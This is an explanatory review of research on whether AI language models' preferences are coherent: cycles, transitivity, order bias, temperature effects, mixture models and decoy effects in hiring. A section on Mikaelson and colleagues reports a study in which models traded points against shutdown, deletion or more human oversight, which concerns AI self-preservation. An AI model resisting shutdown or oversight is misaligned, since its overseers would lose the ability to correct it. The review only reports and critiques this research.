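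*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar fit for seven newer models choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

These results rule out random choice, but they reveal little about choices between options of similar value. A chooser could do well on both measures while choosing at random between similar options. For example, it could have a fixed ranking of 500 options but toss a coin whenever two options are within 20 places of each other. Only about 8% of pairs are that close, so the ranking would predict about 96% of its choices between random pairs. Only about 0.2% of random sets of three would form cycles.

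A low cycle rate can also come from decisiveness. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, options with strengths of 9, 3 and 1 produced a cycle in about 11% of passes. Strengths of 81, 9 and 1 give the same ranking but produce a cycle in only about 2% of passes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, so part of the fall in cycles may come from decisiveness rather than a better ranking. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows their method, includes decisiveness in its measure of coherence.

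The fit also treats whatever inconsistency remains as independent noise, an assumption that Chawla and colleagues tested and rejected.

### When a better option becomes less popular

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested finer distinctions. They used outcomes from the same list to build "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best. A presentation of the same name by their research group, MINT Lab, shows a ladder about human happiness. On the bottom step, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. On the middle step, the original outcome, the person is happy for ten minutes. On the top step, the happiness is more intense than any the person has felt before.

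Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked them. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 ranked all seven steps correctly and chose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons. They also dropped ladders if GPT-5.5 found strong evidence that several steps changed something other than the intended property.

Each model then compared every step with the same 30 statements, in 20 trials per pair, 10 in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose one ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. A curve passes if it never dips. For example, rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but if the fifth rate were 48%, the curve would fail because it drops from 50%.

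When GLM-4.5-Hybrid, a Chinese model, compared steps on the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, it chose the person's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. A dip like this can create a cycle, in which a model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4. Many dips don't create a cycle. If the share of choices for the person's happiness falls from 90% to 85%, the model still prefers it to saving the alligator at both steps, so the dip violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity.

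When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But when the steps were compared with other statements, an average of only 59.5% of the models' curves never dipped. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through a question before answering. In the table, a curve has an upward trend if the trend passed a statistical test, even if the curve dipped along the way.

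| Model | No dips, without reasoning | No dips, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
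| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

The no-dip measure is strict because a curve fails if it dips at any of six steps. If each step independently had about a one in 12 chance of going the wrong way, the pass rate would be 59.5%. The pass rate for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning would correspond to a chance of about one in five per step.

In another way the measure is lenient, because it gives a perfect score to a flat curve, such as that of a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the person becomes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most curves without dips, but it also had the fewest with an upward trend, and its average curve was nearly flat. Nano without reasoning had the opposite pattern, with curves that usually trended upward but often dipped. Nemotron-3-Super without reasoning did well on both measures.

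Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve matched the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls. The average fit was very good (R² = 0.932), but a steadily falling curve would score just as well, so this is weak evidence that the models favoured better outcomes. Their prediction test is more useful because it confirms that the models responded to the improvements. In about 95% of cases, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

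The trials used a temperature of 0, a setting at which software takes the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. This largely removes random variation, but it also exaggerates small differences. If a model gives the ladder's outcome a probability of 51%, it will choose that outcome every time, and if a change of wording lowers the probability to 49%, it will never choose it. At this setting, weak preferences would also produce the nearly unanimous answers that Ajayi and colleagues take as a sign of decisive preferences.

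Some dips may also come from flaws in the ladders. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed the check for unintended changes at every step, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. The models' accuracy in direct comparisons suggests that the order of the steps was usually clear, but a step can be better overall and still add a detail that affects how it compares with something else.

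### Do size and reasoning help?

Reasoning raised the share of curves without dips in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. Among the other models in the table, GLM-4.5-Hybrid got worse with reasoning and the rest improved by at most about four percentage points.

The GPT-5.4 gains are hard to interpret. Upward trends became less common in all three model sizes, so some of the improvement may have come from flatter curves. The researchers also limited GPT-5.4's output to 150 or 200 tokens (short pieces of text) when reasoning was on, but allowed the other reasoning models 3,000. They excluded responses without a readable answer. If the limit cut off longer reasoning, the remaining answers would come disproportionately from easier questions.

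The results of the prediction test were more modest. Ajayi and colleagues compared predictions that used the true steps with predictions that used shuffled ones. The advantage of using the true steps was larger with reasoning on for Nano and Standard, but slightly smaller for Mini.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Mini had more curves without dips than Standard, both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Mistral's Ministral 3B (58.2%), did about as well without reasoning as GPT-5.4 Standard did with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make it more coherent, but they didn't test this. Size also made little difference in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, where the fitted rankings predicted 93.6% of the choices of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 93.4% of those of the far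 larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

The better evidence that capability improves consistency comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which compares 20 models. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67, P < 0.01). But some of the weaker models mostly chose whichever option was in a particular position. Excluding models with a strong position bias left 14 on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant (P = 0.13). On GDPval, a set of tasks from real occupations, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only −0.25 (P = 0.42).

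With so few models, a moderate trend could easily go undetected. Greater capability probably removes crude inconsistencies, such as always choosing the first option, but its effect on subtler ones is unproven.

### When position decides

Mazeika and colleagues treat order effects, where a model's choice depends on which option is listed first, as a sign of indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. So GPT-4o may answer "A" when it has no clear preference. Pooling the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this made the fitted ranking more accurate.

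The car example is persuasive, but the improved fit is weaker evidence. Pooling would improve the fit for any position bias unrelated to the options' values, even one strong enough to override a mild preference.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that averaging a model's choices across both orders of the options can mislead. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment every time it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Its 62% average mostly reflects a tendency to choose the second option rather than a mild preference for waiting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two rates were 94% and 17%. Claude Opus 4.7 preferred to wait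 in either order, choosing the later payment 96% and 92% of the time.

In other prompts, the researchers said that only results within a certain time mattered. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment would arrive in time. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose it 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose it about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. With a two-year deadline, its answer changed every time the researchers swapped their order.

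Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the early payment if the deadline was under ten years. But the later payment arrived at exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly about the deadline would have made the same choices. Moving the later payment to a different time, such as seven years, would distinguish the two explanations. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. But these models may just have had no firm preference once the deadline stopped mattering.

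### Stable order, unstable strength

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested several rules of choice on the same 12 models, all without reasoning. The models chose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models favoured one position at least 95% of the time on average. This does no harm in itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

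After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that the models' choices were highly transitive. When two of a model's choices implied a third, the third was the one implied every time for four models, and 85.7% of the time for the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Random choices would do so 50% of the time. Every model also favoured portfolios with a higher return and a lower risk over portfolios that were worse on both.

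The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others and measured the change in the odds between the original two. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is

2 / (1 + r)

so unchanged odds score 1 and a threefold change scores 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds.

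A fifteenfold change in the odds needn't change which portfolio the model prefers. If the odds fall from 1,500:1 to 100:1, the model still almost always makes the same choice. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength varies, and that this variation matters mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

Decisiveness also lowers a model's score, although it improves the cycle rate that Mazeika and colleagues measured. In Buchanan and Foster's fit, a given difference in value moved Gemma 4's log-odds almost 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. The same disturbance to an option's value would therefore change Gemma 4's odds far more.

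### When a constant answer counts as incoherent

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs instead of cycles. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10, such as less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In another version, choosing 3 brought no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at every level.

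Mikaelson and colleagues called a model's choices coherent if they changed substantially and in one direction as the stakes rose, either gradually or in a single jump. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and category met this standard. They were Gemini 2.5 Pro for restricted capabilities and for deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deletion, and GPT-4o for reduced computing power. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

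Five out of 48 is a poor estimate of how often the models were consistent. The prompt told the models to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 was following instructions. Its ranking was perfectly consistent, but it was counted as showing no trade-off. In at least seven of the 26 combinations counted this way, the model's choices didn't vary at all.

The standard also required choices to change in a regular pattern. GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 ranged from 0% to 100% as the threat of deletion grew more severe, but the pattern was too irregular to count as coherent. With 50 trials per level, a steady trend can easily show a small reversal by chance. The study is better evidence that models rarely weigh such threats smoothly than that they lack consistent preferences.

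### Why the results disagree

The studies differ most in the options they use. Most pairs are easy to compare on a list that includes kayaks and asteroids. The ladders are much harder because they require models to compare slightly better versions of one thing with something quite different. A model may rank intense happiness above mild happiness and still have no settled preference between a happy person and a living alligator, just as a bell didn't settle the child's choice between a bicycle and a pony.

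Forced choice hides a lack of preference, which can look like perfect consistency in one model and incoherence in another. If a model without a preference always picks the option in the same position, pooling the two orders gives a rate of 50% at every step of the ladder, so the curve is flat and passes the consistency test. If small differences in wording decide its answer instead, the curve goes up and down and fails.

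Researchers also set different standards for what counts as consistent. Wasson and colleagues test whether a single ranking holds for every pair at least half the time, and then whether one holds at least 90% of the time. Reasoning before answering also affects the results, at least for GPT-5.4, so findings from models that had to answer with a single letter may not carry over to models that reason first. The models tested also come from different generations. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no longer the newest.

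The choice of measure matters in practice when one AI model judges text written by others. Suppose a judge prefers model X's answers to Y's, Y's to Z's, and Z's to X's. If the evaluators compare every model with Y, X comes first and Z last. If they use Z as the baseline, Y comes first and X last, and if they use X, Z comes first and Y last.

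## Are the cycles in AI choices noise, several rankings, or no ranking?

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues concluded that language models' circular choices often come from several internally consistent rankings. Two months later, Wasson and colleagues reported that a mixture of rankings seldom fits the choices. The two groups studied different models and questions, but their findings disagree mostly because they used different testing methods.

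### Independent noise around one ranking

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, four tasks with 50 items each. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the longer-lived of two radioactive isotopes. In each task, each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, under four prompts and with the items in both orders.

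The researchers then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if the rule requires a rate of at least 80% and the model's rate is 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. Chance alone produces some shortfalls, so the researchers simulated choosers with one ranking and independent noise to estimate how large these would be. The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case.

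Mixing prompts and orders could have caused the excess, so they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess remained, but its size varied enormously. It typically averaged about 9 points per set of three for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess as small as Qwen's hardly matters, and could come from the approximations in the simulation.

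These results count against one ranking with independent noise, but a chooser can break strong transitivity and still have a ranking, as the prison inmates who compared rectangles did. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is harder to reconcile with a ranking, because the model strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings could produce the cycle if its three rates add up to no more than 200%. If the other two rates were 55% and 60%, the rate for sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete could be as high as 85%. But one striking cycle is only an illustration, because 50 items form 19,600 sets of three.

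### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own scores for the items. For each choice, the fitted chooser draws component k with probability w(k). It then tosses a coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule with that component's scores. The coin toss allows for models that say they are picking at random. The chance of choosing a over b is therefore

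P(a, b) = Σ w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × exp(s(k, a)) / (exp(s(k, a)) + exp(s(k, b)))]

where the sum runs over the components. The table gives the effective number of components, exp(−Σ w(k) ln w(k)), which takes account of how often the chooser uses each one. Two equally common components count as 2, but a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Asterisks mark fits that converged poorly, meaning that the fitting procedure did not settle reliably on an answer.

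| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

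Eight of the 28 fits needed only one component, and four converged poorly. The counts near 5 are also doubtful, because the method worked less well on simulated data with five components than with four or fewer.

The better evidence for mixtures comes from prediction. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the models' choices on those pairs. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. It gained most on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or nothing on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues say the fits for jokes and cities were close to one component, but five of the seven models needed more than one for jokes, and four did for cities. Those extra components apparently added little of use.

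In other cases, the mixture doesn't explain the inconsistency. The method fitted OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives with one component and found no second ranking, yet the choices fell short of strong transitivity by nearly 8 points more than noise would predict. A single component can't produce that excess, even with the coin toss.

A good mixture fit doesn't mean that a model holds several sets of values. City populations don't depend on values, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. Similar confusion may explain some of the moral components, such as one in which Gemma 3 12B spared pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a stroller. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking is easier to interpret because it resembled the most common one among human participants, which protected children and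 pregnant women.

The components are also hard to identify from choices between pairs. A chooser who uses a ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half will split every pair 50–50, as would someone tossing a coin. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge having no independent evidence that the components are real.

### A stricter test

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven acts, each violating a different principle, such as fairness, loyalty or avoiding physical harm. Each model was given 12 sets, covering six groups of acts, from severe to mild, in two presentation orders. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the two answers directly, with reasoning turned off.

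The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted each of three descriptions. A set fits a single ranking if the model chose the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair, and a decisive ranking if it did so at least 90% of the time.

| Model | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
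| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, whereas tossing a coin for all 21 pairs would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. The other 24 sets mostly came close to a ranking. In 15 of them, only one of the 35 possible groups of three acts formed a cycle. An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), likewise found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 were generally transitive, with violations only in the versions tuned for chat or instructions.

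The mixture test is much harder to pass when the probabilities are exact. Suppose a model always chooses a over b and b over c, but chooses c over a 10% of the time. The ranking a, b, c fits nearly perfectly and counts as decisive, but the three rates add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of rankings. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test.

If a researcher sampled ten answers per pair, about a third of the time they would never see this model choose c over a, and would conclude that its choices fitted a mixture. Reading the probabilities directly would reveal that it can choose c over a, so it would fail the test. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so narrow misses count the same as large ones.

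Still, mixtures did not explain the cycles in this study. None of the 24 sets that lacked a single ranking fitted a mixture, and all 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single ranking.

This is consistent with the prediction results. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one Bradley–Terry ranking, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly. A mixture can do the first without doing the second. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to choices pooled across prompts and orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit.

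### What averaging can create

If two sets of choices each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a chooser can reproduce it by using the first set's rankings half the time and the second set's the other half. But an average can also fit a mixture when neither set does.

Suppose that in one presentation order, a model always chooses a over b and b over c, but splits evenly between a and c. The rates for a over b, b over c and c over a add up to 2.5, so no mixture of rankings fits. In the other order, it always chooses b over a and c over b, and again splits evenly on a and c, so no mixture fits there either. Averaging the two orders gives 50% for every pair, which a mixture does fit.

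When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The four single rankings were very similar, with physical harm judged worst and disloyalty least bad. Yet none of Gemini's individual sets had fitted a mixture. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. The researchers say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 produced exactly its averaged ranking for one group of acts, in both orders.

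They call the averaged structure an illusion, which seems too strong. If the models had answered only by position, averaging the two orders would have left every pair near 50%, and the four models would have agreed only by chance. Their agreement suggests a shared tendency to treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty. That tendency may only reflect how severe the acts were, because people had rated the physical harm as worse in all six groups. But the averaged ranking could easily mispredict a particular answer from Grok.

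Averaging can also create cycles. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, a beats b 90% of the time in one set of choices, b beats c 60%, and a beats c 90%, which fits the ranking a, b, c. In a second set, the same three rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fits the ranking b, c, a. In the average of the two sets, a beats b 55% of the time, b beats c 75%, and c beats a 55%.

### When the order decides

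Wasson and colleagues could compare the same model and acts in both orders in 30 cases. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of them. In eight of those 26, it changed whether a single ranking fitted.

The figure of 26 includes some very small changes. GPT-5.2's ranking changed in three of its six cases, but only because neighbouring acts swapped places. Grok's changes were much larger. In the one set where it was decisive, its ranking reversed. In one order, it judged a man blocking his wife from leaving home the worst of seven acts. In the other, it judged this the least wrong and an ambassador's joke about stupid Americans the worst. Its preference flipped in 20 of the 21 pairs, so it nearly always favoured the same numbered answer, whichever act it referred to.

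A mistake in matching the numbers to the acts would also reverse a ranking, so a reversal this close to exact is worth checking against the researchers' published probabilities.

A model that chooses by position can appear to have a perfect ranking or a perfect cycle, depending on how researchers order the options within each pair. For example, if a model always picks the first option and the questions are "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c", it appears to rank a first, b second and c third. If the last question is "c or a" instead, it appears to have a cycle, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a.

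*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested nine models for this habit on 18 dilemmas about values. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders for 11 of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for all 18. A model with no preference would do this about a third of the time by chance. When the researchers changed how they accessed the models and allowed reasoning, the share of such dilemmas fell to 22% for both models.

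More than half of Opus's improvement came from switching to different access software, with reasoning off before and after, so reasoning can't explain most of it. Even when allowed to reason at maximum effort, Opus did so for only 18% of its answers.

Order usually matters most when a model has little reason to prefer either option. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed a model's answer more often when the model was less certain. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) found the largest order effect between two kinds of instruction that models otherwise favoured about equally. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), about 83% of the combinations of model and question produced the same answer in all 33 trials, which covered both orders, and the average lean towards the first option was only about 2 percentage points. Some earlier models were much less consistent.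 In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), GPT-4o compared answers to exam questions and picked the same answer in both orders for only 67% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

### How sampling settings change a cycle

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software draws a model's next piece of text, can make the same cycle look weak or absolute. Buchanan and Foster explain that the software divides the model's internal score for each possible answer by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. For two single-letter answers with scores u(a) and u(b) and a temperature of T, the odds are

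P(a) / P(b) = exp((u(a) − u(b)) / T)

Halving the temperature squares the odds that a model chooses one option over another. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time.

| Temperature | Rate for each choice in the cycle | Sum of the three rates | Can a mixture fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 1.76 | Yes |
| 1 | 67% | 2.00 | Just |
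| 0.5 | 80% | 2.40 | No |
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | No |

At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely answer, so a model that makes each choice in a cycle two-thirds of the time will make it every time. The model hasn't changed, but a researcher using that setting would conclude that no mixture of rankings could explain its choices.

Cycles that come from random sampling show the opposite pattern. They become rarer as the temperature falls, because the model picks its most likely option more often, and they disappear when it reaches 0.

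Wasson and colleagues used probabilities at a temperature of 1, while Chawla and colleagues sampled answers at each model's default. Some differences between models in the September study could therefore come from their settings. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and still found imperfect transitivity within a fixed order. Random sampling can't explain that, although the preferences behind the cycles may have been very weak.

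A model that answers at once doesn't literally draw a ranking. The only random step is the software's draw of the answer, so a mixture of rankings only describes the answer probabilities. A model that reasons first could settle on a different point of view each time it writes out its reasoning, which would be much closer to drawing a ranking. But needing many components in the mixture isn't evidence of this, because Qwen 2.5 14B needed more than four for half-lives and doesn't reason first.

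### Is a prompt like hunger?

An animal's hunger can change what it should choose, and an observer who doesn't know how hungry it is may see a cycle in its choices. A prompt can likewise change what a language model should choose. In half of their joke prompts, Chawla and colleagues told the model it was a professional comedian. A comedian and an ordinary listener can reasonably rank jokes differently, so combining choices from both roles could produce a cycle even if the ranking within each role is consistent.

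Chawla and colleagues held the prompt fixed, just as the starling researchers equalised feeding, and the excess inconsistency remained. Changes of role or wording therefore can't be the whole explanation.

But some of a model's instructions may be hidden from the person studying it. Companies and apps often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Won and colleagues found that adding a system prompt written for AI agents shifted Claude Opus 4.8's choice rates by an average of 17 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 13. Opus also stopped refusing to choose, which it had done in 85 of 720 trials without the prompt. It reasoned before 78% of its answers to the English questions, but only 21% of its answers to the Korean ones.

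The comparison with hunger has limits. An animal's state changes as it eats, and can carry over from one choice to the next. A model that answers each question in a new conversation starts from the same state every time. If its settings and instructions are also fixed, only the options and their order differ between questions.

The options might still change which considerations affect the model's choice. For example, social status might affect a choice between an athlete and an executive, while age might affect a choice between an executive and an old woman. A model that used different considerations for different pairs could have neither an overall ranking nor a fixed mixture of rankings. The forager that used a different background rate for each pair of foods chose in a circle for a similar reason. Such changes in considerations might explain the cycles that mixtures don't, but neither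 study tested this.

Order effects, where a model's choice depends on which option is listed first, are the hardest inconsistencies to defend as sensible. Hunger changes what food is worth to an animal, and giving a model a role changes whose judgement the user wants, but swapping two options changes neither. Taking the first option is a harmless way to break a tie, but the need to break ties can't justify reversing a strong moral judgement.

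An order effect could still be adaptive if better answers tended to come first in training, but the model should then favour the same position in every answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by about 16 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but the last-listed one by about 23 points in yes-or-no questions. Anyone defending both effects as adaptive would have to show that the model's training rewarded opposite positions in the two formats.

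## Does the company an option keeps change an AI model's choice?

Adding a third option gives a model something to compare the first two with, while swapping the order of those two gives it no new information about them. People and some animals choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also available. Much of the evidence for similar effects in AI models comes from models that companies have since replaced.

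### A weaker candidate who helps a stronger one

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. One was a nursing job that required experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, which the prompt described as equally important. One candidate, the target, had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and another, the competitor, had 6 and 3. A third, the decoy, had 2 and 5, and so was worse than the target in both skills but worse than the competitor only in clinical decision-making.

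The researchers listed the candidates in every order and measured how often each model chose the target with and without the decoy. Both models chose the target more often with the decoy in every job, except that GPT-4 showed no significant shift when hiring a mechanical engineer. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4.

The target's own share rose when a third candidate was added. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen, and no fixed mixture of rankings can violate it. Position bias can't explain the rise either, because a model that chose only by position would, averaged over all orders, pick the target half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

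Position still mattered a lot. In one ordering for the nursing job, the decoy raised GPT-4's chance of choosing the target from nearly 0 to nearly 1. GPT-4's 600 answers per menu also came from only six orderings of the same text, so the low P values (below 0.01) show that the shift was real for those prompts, but not that it would occur with different wording.

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications. Decoys that were worse than only one option, the target or the competitor, helped that option. Decoys that were worse than both had little effect.

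The engineering job shows why testing only one decoy can mislead. The target had a PhD and 3 years of design experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the original decoy a master's degree and 2 years. When the decoy had a PhD too, GPT-4 did shift towards the target. Rath and colleagues likewise found a decoy effect in people only when it was especially easy to see that the decoy was worse than the target. For GPT-3.5, the decoy increased preference for the target only if the two had the same gender, which the prompt signalled with "his" or "her". Matching genders made no overall difference for GPT-4.

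Warning GPT-4 about the decoy effect didn't reliably reduce its bias. The warning explained the effect, gave an example and advised the model to ignore any candidate who was worse than another on every qualification. The bias shrank or reversed for two jobs but grew slightly for the other four. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### How closely does this resemble the animal effect?

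The effect has the same direction as in fruit bats, slime moulds and, on average, capuchins, but not hummingbirds. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the bat experiment measured only how the bats split their choices between the two original foods. By the stricter standard of regularity, the evidence is clearer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for birds and monkeys.

The models' conditions only partly matched the capuchins'. In the nursing job, the target and the competitor each had nine years of experience in total, so the models, like the capuchins, faced a near tie between the two main options. An employer who follows the prompt loses nothing when a decoy breaks that tie. But the capuchins stopped responding to the decoy when they had to hurry, whereas the models responded to it while answering with a single letter and writing no reasoning.

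The models also read exact numbers, while a bat tastes fruit. In people, the attraction effect is robust when options are numerical but rare when people see the options, according to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023). In the paper's new experiments, more than 4,800 people showed the effect for visible quantities such as a bottle's volume, but it reversed in about 6,000 people who saw qualities such as colour. The hiring experiment therefore more closely resembles people reading numbers than animals choosing food.

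Howes and colleagues explain the effect in people as a reasonable inference, since an option that beats another is probably better than average. Two of the hiring results fit that explanation poorly. Sharing a gender doesn't make a comparison between candidates more informative about a nurse's skill. And when the extra candidate was better than the target but had no work permit, the models tended, though less consistently, to shift towards the target. Someone making the inference should shift away from the target, because it lost the comparison. People shopping for consumer products have mostly shifted towards the target too, so the models may have learned a human pattern without the reasoning Howes and colleagues use to explain it.

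### Third options in newer tests

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models, as well as a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes the models less likely to choose the target. The maps of where each effect occurs differed somewhat between the models and people. Context still affected the models' responses when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a choice.

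*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on film recommendations. The models broke independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59% of tests, but transitivity in only 5% to 13%. In 37% to 65% of tests, they broke contraction consistency, which requires the film chosen from a long list to remain the choice from any shorter version of that list that includes it.

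Upadhyay concludes that the models handle pairs much better than larger sets. Chance accounts for some of the gap. A recommender that chose at random would break contraction consistency half the time if the shorter list had two films, and more often if it had three or more. Choosing at random between pairs, it would produce a cycle among three films only a quarter of the time. A real difference probably remains, since the models' cycle rates were well below a quarter while their contraction failures were not clearly below a half. But the films were ordinary ones, not decoys meant to favour one choice, so the result can't show whether the models respond to decoys as people do.

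Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment included more capable models. By their measure, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about three for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between five and six for GPT-4o. The added portfolio gave neither of the others a special advantage, so the change is not evidence of a decoy effect.

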